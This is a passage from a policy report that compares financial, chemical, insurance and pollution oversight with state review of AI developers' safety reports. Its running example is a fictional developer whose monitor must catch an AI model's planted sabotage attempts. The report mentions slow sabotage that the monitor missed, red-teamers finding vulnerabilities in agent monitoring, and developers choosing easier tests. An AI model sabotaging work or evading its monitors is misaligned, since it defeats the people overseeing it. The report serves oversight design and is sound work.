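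*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared large banks' reported exceptions, which are days when trading losses exceeded a bank's own risk estimate, with their capital in the previous quarter. Banks had substantially more exceptions after their equity capital fell, so their estimates had become too low when they most needed to save capital. Underreporting was most frequent when the financial system was under high stress and among banks with larger trading businesses.

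The Basel rules in force at the time let banks save a lot of capital by underreporting risk, because they multiplied reported value-at-risk by at least three to set the capital requirement. A bank that reported $10 million when the true figure was $15 million would hold $30 million instead of $45 million. The multiplier rose from 3 to 3.4 at the fifth exception in a year, which changed how much the bank could gain from a low estimate. Begley and colleagues used this jump to test the motive a second time, and the result supported their explanation.

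A sudden rise in market volatility is the main alternative explanation. Value-at-risk models rely on past prices, so even an honest bank will have more exceptions when volatility jumps, and the same turmoil can reduce its capital. The jump in the multiplier helps to separate the two explanations, but researchers can't tell from the number of exceptions what anyone at the bank intended.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied loans that several banks make together. Each bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default. Since the borrower is the same, any difference between the estimates has to come from the banks. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. This held when Plosser and Santos followed the same bank over time, so the pattern wasn't only due to some banks always being more optimistic.

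Across a portfolio, banks' estimates of the chance of default differed by as much as one percentage point. For a typical $100 million corporate loan under the Basel formula, lowering the estimated chance of default from 2 to 1 percent cuts the required capital from about $9.2 million to $7.4 million. Plosser and Santos calculated that such differences could improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third, for example from 9 to 12 percent. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the loans' interest rates, so they seem to have been less informative as well as too low.

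This method shows which banks are more optimistic than others, but not whether any bank's estimate is accurate. If every bank halved its estimate, the comparison would show no disagreement.

### Local supervisors working for a central one

In the euro area, the European Central Bank makes the main decisions about large banks but relies heavily on national supervisors for information. In *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2021) modeled what happens when a local supervisor inspects banks, a central supervisor decides what to do with the results, and the two have different goals.

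In a made-up example, a bank has a 10 percent chance of being in severe trouble and a 20 percent chance of being in moderate trouble. The local supervisor thinks closing a severely troubled bank is worth $20 million to its region, but closing a moderately troubled one would cost the region $10 million. An inspection costs $1 million. If the local supervisor makes the decision, it closes the bank only when the trouble is severe, so the inspection has an expected value of $2 million and is worth doing.

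Now suppose the central supervisor decides, and would close the bank whether its trouble is severe or moderate. For the local supervisor, an expected loss of $2 million from closing a moderately troubled bank cancels the expected gain of $2 million from closing a severely troubled one. The local supervisor has no reason to spend $1 million on the inspection, so even severe trouble may go unnoticed.

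In Carletti and colleagues' model, central decisions aren't always worse, because a tougher central supervisor may also raise the standards that banks have to meet. The overall effect on risk depends on whether these higher standards outweigh the drawback of central decisions. That drawback matters less if the central supervisor can collect the information itself. The model contains no data, so it can't show which influence is stronger in practice.

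California's emergency office is in a similar position to the local supervisor, because the Attorney General decides whether to sue over an incident report. If the office would rather help Pellworm repair its monitor than see it sued, it may ask fewer questions about a report to avoid having to consider forwarding it to the Attorney General. That could happen even if everyone in both offices cared about catastrophic risk.

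### Strictness, resources, mandate and number

A legislature that wants better reports could hire more reviewers, give an agency a narrower job or add a second agency. The banking studies don't test these choices separately.

| What differs between supervisors | Most relevant evidence | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Banks reported more bad loans under federal examiners; stricter regulators enforced more restatements | Federal and state examiners also differ in resources and aims |
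| Resources | State regulators with less money and expertise were more lenient | States don't set these budgets at random |
| Mandate | State regulators were more lenient when the local economy was weak | A weak economy also makes loans harder to value |
| Number | Supervision became more lenient when joint oversight gave way to alternation | The tougher supervisor was then absent from every other examination |

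The evidence is strongest on the effects of strictness, because the rotation sends different examiners to the same bank. But a legislature can't make an agency strict just by ordering it to be, so it has to find out what makes examiners lenient, and the evidence on that is weaker.

Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment explained more of the state regulators' leniency than anything else they tested. A state regulator that closes a bank may hurt local borrowers, and the FDIC is less concerned with any one state. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found that regulators with less money and expertise were more lenient, but the published version, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), says only that resources mattered "to some extent". Neither version found evidence that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of getting jobs there.

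Federal agencies are not always strict. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Agarwal and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that attributed the failure largely to delayed action caused by inconsistent oversight from two federal agencies, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC. The Office of Thrift Supervision, the more lenient of the two, got more than a tenth of its revenue from Washington Mutual's fees.

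The case is also a warning against relying on the number of supervisors, because the bank had two and the stricter one didn't act in time to save it. *A Tale of Two Supervisors* found that banks did improve after a second supervisor arrived. But that supervisor also knew more about banks than the first, so the study doesn't show whether a second securities regulator would have had the same effect.

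The change to alternating examinations comes closest to testing whether the number of supervisors matters. Before the change, a bank had both federal and state oversight in every period. Afterwards it had only one or the other, and supervision became significantly more lenient. However, supervision might have stayed just as strict if federal examiners had come every year without the state ones. Bank resolution plans, which two American agencies review together, offer more direct evidence on shared review.

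### Applying this to AI developers

Banks' reports are much easier to compare than AI developers' reports. A liquidity ratio has one official definition, and the supervisor usually has other data to check it against. PwC's *How transparent are European banks?* reports that after a European Central Bank check, 13 banks corrected some of their main ratios and 22 corrected information about credit risk. One bank had given its liquidity ratio for a single date instead of the 12-month average the template called for.

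An official could not correct Pellworm's monitoring figure in the same way, because no rule defines which sabotage attempts a monitor must catch.

The lack of outcomes to check estimates against is a more serious problem. Suppose a bank says its trading losses will exceed a certain amount on one day in a hundred, but the true rate is one in ten. If such losses occur independently, the chance of having no more than one in three months is about 1 percent, so a supervisor would have good reason to doubt the bank's figure by then.

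Suppose ten AI developers each put their chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the true chance is again ten times higher. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years would still be 37 percent, compared with about 90 percent if the developers were right. An agency would therefore learn little from a decade without a catastrophe about whether to believe them, and a catastrophe would do more harm than a bad quarter at a bank.

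Supervisors can partly overcome this problem by checking predictions about smaller events. Pellworm could predict how many of its model's unauthorized actions the monitor will miss over the next three months, and someone could then check a random sample of the logs. This would test the monitor and the company's honesty about it, but linking small failures to catastrophic ones would still require judgment.

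Examiners also work inside the largest American banks for much of the year, where they can read internal documents and question the people who wrote them. Tarullo (2026) argues that bank supervision has few, if any, parallels in other regulation, because it goes well beyond enforcing existing law. None of the three state laws provides for examiners to work inside a developer. Changing examiners at a bank may therefore have much larger effects than changing who reads a ten-page summary from Pellworm.

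The European Banking Authority also reviews bank supervisors' own work. Its *Peer review on Pillar 3 Disclosures* (2026) examined whether supervisors had put the disclosure rules into their manuals and had proper arrangements for checking banks' reports. A similar review of DIGIT and California's emergency office could show whether they have a settled way of checking developers' filings.

The evidence on self-produced estimates probably transfers best, because developers share the banks' motive. Banks skewed their estimates in their own favor most when they were short of capital. A developer is in a similar position when a result is close to a threshold that would force it to stop using a model. Pellworm had promised to stop unsupervised runs if the monitor's catch rate fell below 90 percent, and its first test gave 92. An agency with little time should look hardest at results like that one,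 particularly if the developer chose the test. But if Pellworm learned that officials focused on close results, it would have a reason to choose easier tests and report 98.

An agency could make that harder by copying Plosser and Santos's comparison. It could give every developer the same 200 recorded work sessions, 20 of which contain sabotage, and ask which ones its monitor flags. Differences between the results would come from the monitors rather than the tests. The sessions would have to change every time, or developers could train their monitors on them. As with the shared loans, the test would not reveal a weakness shared by all the monitors. It would also miss anything specific to how a company uses its own models.

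The findings on mandate apply less directly. Many of the leading developers are in California, and their employees pay taxes there, so state officials have some reason to protect the industry. Commerce, which would receive the reports under the FRONTIER Act, is also responsible for promoting American business. These facts don't show that either office would be lenient, but state bank examiners' response to unemployment is a reason to watch for leniency. Developers cover the running costs of New York's office, as savings banks did for the Office of Thrift Supervision. But a bank could change supervisors by changing its charter, while a developer would have to give up its users in New York to avoid DIGIT.

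## When several agencies must judge the same document

In the bank examinations compared so far, state and federal supervisors mostly took turns. For a bank's resolution plan, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC read the same document in the same months, and neither can reject it alone. Britain's regulators for dangerous chemical sites act as a single authority. American insurance regulators let one state do the main review.

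| | Bank resolution plan (US) | COMAH safety report (Britain) | Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company files | A plan for its own orderly bankruptcy | A demonstration that it has taken all measures necessary against major accidents | A confidential summary of its own view of its risks and capital |
| Who reads it | Separate teams at the Federal Reserve and the FDIC | The safety regulator and the environmental regulator | The lead state, which may share it with other states |
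| How readers settle a disagreement | The milder finding prevails | Inside the authority, before it writes to the company | The lead state does the review; other states keep their own powers |

### What a resolution plan contains

The investment bank Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy filing in September 2008 led to the termination of more than 900,000 derivatives contracts. The people winding the company down had to collect information from 2,700 software applications. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required large financial companies to plan for their own failure. These resolution plans, or living wills, describe how a company could go through ordinary bankruptcy without seriously harming the financial system. The most important part of a plan sets out the company's assumptions, the steps it would take, how it would pay for them and which weaknesses it still has to fix.

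The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Resolution Plans* (2016) that each of the two agencies assigned five or six people to review each of the largest companies' plans. These teams took about two weeks to check that each plan contained everything required, about two months to assess it, and up to two more months to compare particular issues across companies. Senior staff from both agencies then tried to agree on findings, and each agency's board voted separately.

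At first, review teams needed permission to show each other their internal papers. The FDIC began to relax that rule in 2014, but neither it nor the Federal Reserve wanted a combined team. FDIC officials said their board had to rely on its own analysis. Federal Reserve officials expected a combined team to save little time, since most of the work was reading.

The agencies sort weaknesses into two classes, which they defined in a 2019 rule. A deficiency is a weakness that both agencies believe could undermine the plan. A shortcoming raises questions about whether the plan would work, but at least one agency considers it less serious than a deficiency. According to GAO's 2025 report *Financial Company Bankruptcies*, a company generally has 90 days to correct a deficiency but can address a shortcoming in its next plan. If the agencies can't agree that a weakness is even a shortcoming, they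 describe it in their letter without making a formal finding.

The agencies can impose penalties only if they jointly find that a plan is not credible or would not lead to an orderly bankruptcy. If the company then fails to fix the plan, the agencies may jointly raise its capital requirements or limit its growth, and after two more years they can make it sell parts of its business.

### The rounds from 2014 to 2026

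| Announced | Plans | What both agencies found | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | 2013 plans of 11 of the largest filers | Shortcomings for each company to address | The FDIC found all 11 plans not credible; the Federal Reserve did not |
| April 2016 | 2015 plans of the eight largest US banks | Five plans not credible | The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan; the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's |
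| November 2022 | 2021 plans of the same eight | One shortcoming, at Citigroup | No difference announced |
| June 2024 | 2023 plans of the same eight | Weaknesses at four banks | The FDIC called Citigroup's a deficiency; the Federal Reserve called it a shortcoming |
| May 2026 | 2025 plans of the same eight and 56 foreign banks | No deficiencies or shortcomings | No difference announced |

In 2014 the Federal Reserve's board pointed out that the agencies had never expected the first plans to be more than a foundation. Without the board's vote, the FDIC's verdict had no legal effect. The agencies agreed on a letter to each company, which listed problems and asked for specific changes, such as a simpler legal structure.

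The companies still didn't know what the agencies would accept. Nearly all of the eight large banking companies that GAO interviewed considered "credible" a subjective standard that the agencies had not clearly defined. The FDIC had written a framework for judging credibility but kept it confidential, and the Federal Reserve was still writing its own. The feedback letters were also confidential, so one bank could not ask another what its letter said.

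The letters also came late. Companies filed every year, and the agencies took about nine months on average to respond, partly because they had to agree on the wording. That left three months before the next filing, and a company could need all three to get its board to approve a new plan. The largest companies had to file their 2014 plans before they had any feedback on the 2013 ones.

GAO recommended in April 2016 that the agencies publish their frameworks and lengthen the filing cycle. The agencies announced their next results a day later. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they released the feedback letters with few redactions and published an explanation of how they reached their decisions. They also jointly rejected plans for the first time. Each agency rejected six of the eight plans, but only five of those rejections were for the same plans, so neither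 agency was consistently stricter.

The five banks had until October 1 to correct their plans. Wells Fargo failed to fix two of its three deficiencies, and in December the agencies barred it from setting up new international bank entities or acquiring nonbank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after the bank submitted another revision.

The 2019 rule required the largest American banks to file plans every two years and most other filers every three. It had the more complex companies alternate between full and narrower plans, and it set time limits for the agencies' feedback.

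### The split over Citigroup

The dispute in 2024 concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A failing bank has to close or transfer them without running out of money. The Federal Reserve (2024) and the FDIC described in a joint letter to Citigroup how they had tested its ability to do this. They changed the assumptions in the bank's own scenario and asked it for new calculations, first in a hurry and then again after its usual internal checks.

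Citigroup's systems could not take in the new assumptions. Unreliable data also contributed to materially inaccurate estimates of the cash and capital the bank would need. The agencies agreed on these facts but classified the weakness differently. The FDIC considered it a deficiency because of its size and effect, while the Federal Reserve's board considered it a shortcoming. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024) explains that, under the rule, a split of this kind counts as a shortcoming.

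The FDIC's own board was also divided. Hill (2024), in *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill*, explained that he had voted against finding a deficiency because supervisors were already pursuing the underlying data problems through enforcement actions and Citigroup's managers were working on them. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2022) had already reported a data-quality shortcoming in Citigroup's previous plan, and it was still open in 2024. Other directors could reasonably have concluded that a problem that had lasted so long warranted a deficiency.

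The label changed what Citigroup had to submit and when. For a deficiency, the bank would normally have had until about September 18, 2024, to send a corrected plan. Instead, it had to describe the repairs by September 1 and show, with independent confirmation, that it had finished them by July 1, 2025.

In the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026), the agencies announced that all four banks had satisfactorily addressed their derivatives weaknesses. The announcement came 23 months after the finding. A stricter label might have led the banks to finish sooner, or it might only have produced a hastier plan, since 90 days is not long to rebuild a large bank's data systems.

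The agencies have agreed on the documents but not on the process. Jonathan Gould, who sits on the FDIC's board as Comptroller of the Currency, abstained from the vote to release the 2026 letters, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026). In *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*, Hill said that the FDIC was rethinking many aspects of how it plans for a large bank's failure and that he expected to discuss parts of the joint process with the Federal Reserve.

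So far the FDIC has proposed changes only to a separate rule of its own, under which large insured banks file plans with it alone. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) says the proposal would cut more than half of the required content. According to KPMG, the FDIC would also stop ruling on whether these plans are credible. Sanneh's *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* (2026) reports that Hill would rather have quick access to a failing bank's operating data than a long narrative from the bank. Freshfields notes that the joint regime is not under revision for now.

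### Why the agencies found fewer weaknesses

GAO counted 20 deficiencies and about 154 shortcomings in the plans that companies filed from 2013 to 2023. Of these, 86 percent were in plans from the first three years. Officials at both agencies told GAO that the plans had matured.

They probably had, but the count of weaknesses would have fallen for other reasons as well. After 2019 companies filed less often, and some of their plans covered less. A count of weaknesses, like a count of bank restatements, also depends partly on the reviewer, and the reviewers changed. By the time of the clean result in 2026, the FDIC's chairman was the man who had opposed the finding against Citigroup.

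It is unclear which part of the process helped, because the agencies published their criteria, released the letters and issued their first joint rejections in the same month. Banks that improved their next plans may have been responding to clearer instructions or to the prospect of penalties.

The evidence for specific feedback is better. In the 2014 letters, the agencies asked companies to deal with the risk that trading partners would end their contracts at once, as had happened to Lehman. At least eight of the 11 largest filers then joined an industry protocol that delays such terminations, and at least nine reported simplifying their structures. These changes match the requests so closely that the letters probably contributed to them, although some companies told GAO that resolution planning had only sped up or expanded projects already under way.

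The Office of Financial Research (2016), a research body inside the Treasury, was less impressed. A company can remain extremely complex after closing a few hundred subsidiaries, and judging from the limited data in the public filings, the Office did not think the banks had made their operations less complex.

None of the largest banks has yet used its plan in a bankruptcy. Around half of the larger filers and outside experts that GAO interviewed did not expect a plan to serve as a playbook if a company failed. Several thought the planning was more useful than the document. Most of the smaller companies in GAO's sample saw little or no benefit from either the planning or the document.

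### One authority for chemical sites

In Britain, companies that keep very large quantities of dangerous substances must follow the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations. According to HSE's *COMAH Safety reports*, an operator in the higher of two tiers must submit a safety report showing that it has taken all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. It must review the report at least every five years.

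The operator sends its report to the competent authority. In England, this is the Environment Agency acting jointly with the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), or with the nuclear regulator at nuclear sites. The agencies divide the work under a memorandum of understanding. According to *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*, a government policy paper, HSE normally leads on risks to people, and the Environment Agency leads on risks to the environment. A spill that could poison both workers and a river concerns both agencies, but the operator receives one set of conclusions. If the authority concludes from the report that the safety measures are seriously deficient, it must prohibit the operation.

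Because the British authority issues a single judgment, operators avoid the position American banks were in during 2014, when one agency called their plans unacceptable and the other did not. The public also learns less, because a dispute between two assessors may never become public, whereas anyone can read about the disagreement between the FDIC and the Federal Reserve over Citigroup.

British regulators also wrote their criteria much earlier. They drafted an assessment manual, consulted industry on it and tested it while preparing for the 1999 regulations. The American bank regulators published their framework almost four years after the first plans arrived.

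Two of the criteria in HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (technical aspects)* are that a report should show a clear link between the safety measures and the hazards it describes, and that it should demonstrate how the measures will prevent foreseeable failures. A list of equipment would not satisfy either criterion, because both require an argument.

An AI agency could borrow both almost unchanged. Pellworm, the fictional developer, describes slow sabotage as a hazard and its monitor as a safeguard, but the monitor missed every slow attempt in the first test. An assessor looking for the link between this hazard and a safeguard would find only Pellworm's decision to remove its model's access to test data.

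Criteria also become outdated. HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (Technical aspects)* notes that the authority introduced a new manual in July 2006, and warns that some of the guidance's own references are out of date and that its text may not reflect current thinking. Chemical plants last for decades, but AI models are replaced much faster, so an agency that left its criteria unchanged for even two years would be asking about models that developers had stopped using.

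Assessors judge whether a report's case is convincing on its face (prima facie). Inspectors then check the site. The report helps them decide where to look, so even one that reveals poor safety can be useful.

The Buncefield oil depot, north of London, fell under the stricter tier of these rules. In December 2005 a gauge on one of its tanks stuck, a backup switch failed to stop the flow, and the overflowing petrol exploded, injuring 43 people. An assessor can learn from a report that a tank has a backup switch, but someone has to test the switch on site to find out whether it works.

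Britain has no equivalent of GAO's public tally of weaknesses, so it is hard to tell whether safety reports improved from one round to the next, let alone whether joint assessment was the reason. COMAH is good evidence that two regulators with different concerns can run one review for more than 25 years, but much weaker evidence that a joint review produces better reports than two separate reviews would.

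### One lead state for insurers

States regulate American insurers, and a large group may own companies in dozens of them. Since about 2015, most groups with more than $1 billion in annual premiums have had to file an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). It describes how the group manages risk, which risks it faces, and whether it has enough capital to cover them. The group chooses its own methods, much as an AI developer does in its framework.

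*ORSA GM 2025*, a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, explains that an insurer files with its lead state. That state reviews the report and may share it with other states, which insurers disliked from the beginning. Baker Tilly's *NAIC ORSA implementation subgroup adopts regulator best practices* describes how regulators eventually wrote down practices for keeping a report confidential when several states worked on the same insurance group.

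Before the requirement took effect, the regulators held three trial rounds. Only 13 groups took part in the first (*NAIC Panel Seeking to Attract More Groups, Insurers in Third ORSA Pilot*, 2014). For the second, regulators asked for volunteers to submit complete, unredacted reports with real figures (ThinkAdvisor, 2012). In the third, which ran from October 2014 to June 2015, companies could discuss their reports with the regulators and get comments before they had to file formally (NAIC's *Observations of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group*).

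The regulators shared their findings with the whole industry, including insurers that had not volunteered. *US Orsa pilot reports lack clarity* reported that they asked for clearer reports, with more about how insurers reduced their risks and how much capital they held. PwC (2015) compared the comments across the rounds and found that regulators liked the descriptions of risk management best. They also found it helpful when an insurer ranked its material risks, and wanted more on how companies chose which risks to include, how they spotted new ones and how much risk they were prepared to accept.

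In May 2016, after regulators had reviewed 70 formal filings, NAIC's adviser Elisabetta Russo told an industry audience that insurers had disclosed too little about business strategy and had not stress-tested all the key risks (Carrier Management (2016)). An insurer that plans to double its sales of flood cover next year is taking on a risk that this year's figures won't show, as is a developer about to give a model access to its training computers.

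Practice did not solve the problem permanently. In later comments that the NAIC collected on the guidance manual, a state regulator complained that some newer filers sent too little detail and that some filers had removed significant amounts of information. The regulator pointed to the manual's requests for a "summary" or "high-level summary". The state AI laws also ask for a summary, and developers' lawyers can read that word as narrowly as insurers did.

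The trial rounds are not a reliable measure of progress, because the first insurers were volunteers, who were probably better prepared than the rest, and later rounds included different companies. The average report could have gotten worse even if every insurer's reports improved. The record does support telling all filers about common faults. A lead agency can do this because it sees every report, and it can keep filers anonymous if there are enough of them.

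### Chemical safety in parallel

The United States divided chemical safety between two agencies without giving them a common document to judge. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process-safety standard in 1992 to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule in 1996 to protect people outside the plant. Many plants fall under both, and for the most dangerous processes the prevention requirements are nearly identical. But a company sends a risk management plan only to the EPA, while OSHA expects it to keep its safety documents on site, where inspectors may ask for them.

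On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer company in West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The company had filed a plan with the EPA, but it covered only ammonia because ammonium nitrate was on neither the EPA's nor OSHA's list for these programs. OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985.

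The company had told the Texas health department that it kept up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, but had not told the Department of Homeland Security, whose separate chemical security program required a report. Nobody had compared the two agencies' lists of sites.

President Obama responded on August 1, 2013, with Executive Order 13650. It set up a working group under the EPA, the Labor Department (which includes OSHA) and Homeland Security, and told agencies to share data, coordinate inspections and consider changing their rules. The order left the programs separate and didn't require the agencies to agree on an assessment of any plant.

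Agencies found it easier to share data than to change their rules. The EPA tightened its rule in 2017, withdrew most of the changes in 2019 and strengthened the rule again in 2024, but did not add ammonium nitrate to its list. OSHA asked for comments on revising its standard in December 2013 and had not issued a new one a decade later. Better coordination would have helped Homeland Security find the plant in West, but it could not have made the EPA or OSHA regulate a substance that neither program covered. Sharing reports among state AI offices would likewise not close the gap in their laws on stolen model weights.

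### Rules for a shared review of AI reports

Illinois, whose two reviewing agencies need not agree about an incident report, is the obvious place for a tie-break rule.

Choosing a rule for combining the agencies' judgments means choosing which mistakes to make more often. Suppose two agencies make independent mistakes, and each recognizes a severe weakness 80 percent of the time and wrongly calls a minor one severe 10 percent of the time.

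| Rule for calling a weakness severe | Severe weaknesses caught | Minor weaknesses wrongly called severe |
|---|---|---|
| One agency decides | 80% | 10% |
| Both must agree, as for bank deficiencies | 64% | 1% |
| Either is enough | 96% | 19% |

The bank rule makes wrongful findings rare, but it would miss more than a third of the severe weaknesses. It also makes a finding easier for a company to avoid, since the company only has to persuade one of the two agencies. If the agencies tend to make the same mistakes, the three rules give more similar results.

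Whether one agency can act alone should depend on what its finding leads to. Another monitoring test within 30 days does a developer little harm even if it turns out to be unnecessary, so either agency should be able to demand one. A penalty is harder to undo, so there is a better case for requiring both to agree. The bank regulators attached both consequences to the same finding, so when they disagreed over Citigroup, the bank avoided the short deadline as well as the process that can lead to penalties.

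The evidence for publishing criteria and giving written feedback is fairly good. Banks without them didn't know what to fix, and GAO, which had no stake in the outcome, heard this from companies of several sizes. But that evidence comes from what companies said they needed. Nobody has compared similar companies with and without published criteria.

Feedback also has to arrive before the next report is due. If DIGIT took nine months to answer the summary that Pellworm filed on April 30, 2027, its answer would come on January 30, 2028. By then Pellworm would have filed three more summaries, possibly all with the same fault. DIGIT could send a short reply on urgent points within a month and a fuller one once a year.

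An agency that sets a resubmission deadline also needs to define what counts as success. The agencies told Citigroup that adequate proof would consist of its own test results and independent confirmation that it had finished the repairs, that its controls worked and that its calculations were reliable. DIGIT could ask Pellworm for the same after a failed monitoring test. It could also change the sabotage attempts before Pellworm resubmits, as the bank regulators changed Citigroup's scenario, so that Pellworm would have to show that the monitor worked on attempts its engineers had not seen.

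## Independent checks on developers' reports and what they have found

An official at DIGIT who reads that Pellworm's monitor caught 41 of 50 planted sabotage attempts can't confirm the figure from the report itself. Someone outside the company has to examine the records, repeat the test or attack the monitor.

### What an outsider can test

An outside reviewer can check whether Pellworm, the fictional developer, kept the promises in its framework, whether a statement in its filing is true, or whether its safeguards are good enough. Pellworm could keep every promise and report every figure correctly and still rely on a monitor that no competent engineer would trust.

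| Question | What Pellworm's reviewer would do | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its own framework? | Check that unsupervised runs stopped once the catch rate fell below 90 percent | Framework, records of the model's work, internal approvals, interviews |
| Is a claim accurate? | Recount the 41 catches and repeat some of the attempts | Test transcripts, scoring rules, and the same versions of the model and monitor |
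| Are the safeguards adequate? | Invent new ways past the monitor and judge the remaining risk | The working model and monitor, time with the engineers, and freedom to choose the tests |

Checking compliance takes the least technical skill, and it is what Illinois will require. California's law lets developers choose their own standards (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*), so how much a compliance check reveals depends on what the company promised. If Pellworm had promised only to "consider" stopping unsupervised runs, an auditor could hardly find a breach.

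Testing whether safeguards are adequate takes the most access. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the research nonprofit METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer with only Anthropic's documents would probably have missed them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes auditors truthful comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which measures their pollution in three seasons. The plant chose and paid the firm.

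The rules already included safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit would typically have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

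In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants to use it. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

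Near the end, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system without telling the auditors in advance, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. For airborne particles, they looked at how many readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings just within the limit | Colleges' readings just within the limit |
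|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the particle limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining does not fully explain the improvement.

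About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the other plants. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within legal limits barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

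Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to receive pay for accuracy, which suggests the pay had a separate effect, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. About 30 percent of plants filed no audit in a typical year, and the new system did not change that.

### Choosing and paying AI auditors

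In Illinois, developers choose and pay their own auditors, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Despite the state's independence rules, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Very large developers would also hire their own verifiers under the FRONTIER Act.

In November 2026, a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the state did so, a developer could no longer drop an auditor for being strict.

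But a developer can also withhold access. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Even so, METR employee Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Having the state assign auditors would therefore work best if the law also gave auditors a right to the access they need. Otherwise, a company that disliked one year's findings could give the next auditor less access.

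Central payment would be easy to arrange in New York, where developers already cover DIGIT's running costs. DIGIT could collect audit fees in the same way and pay the auditors itself. The California panel also proposed a surcharge on audit fees, but the money would go to a public computing service, so developers would still pay their auditors directly. The fee has to be enough to fund a proper review, whoever pays it. If a proper review of Pellworm would take four specialists two months, an agency should be suspicious of a firm that offers to do it in a week.

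An agency could recheck a sample of the claims within each audit. Repeating one whole audit in five would achieve little, because there are only about ten developers. Suppose Pellworm's auditor has approved 100 factual claims, five of them false, and a second team rechecks 20 at random. The team would have about a 68 percent chance of catching at least one false claim. Pellworm would have to keep the versions of the model and monitor that it tested, since a later update could change the result.

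Paying auditors for accuracy suits only questions with a measurable answer. An agency could reward an auditor whose figure for the monitor's catch rate agreed with the second team's. It should not reward agreement on whether Pellworm's remaining risk is acceptable, because auditors would then try to guess the second team's opinion.

Better audits may also do little to change a developer's conduct if nobody acts on the findings. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator had the utilities cut off at least once at about a tenth of the plants. California, by contrast, has not yet announced a penalty under SB 53.

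### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk documents show what an outside reader can add. Anthropic published the first of these documents, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), in October 2025 as practice for duties it might later have under its own policy. The report argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe.

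Anthropic released its pilot sabotage risk report with an internal review and one from METR. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts so METR could judge whether the redactions hid anything important. METR agreed with the company's assessment of the risk.

METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented", though further analysis would have improved the report in places. METR published separate reviews of the version dated February 11 and one it received on March 3, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later version (METR, 2026).

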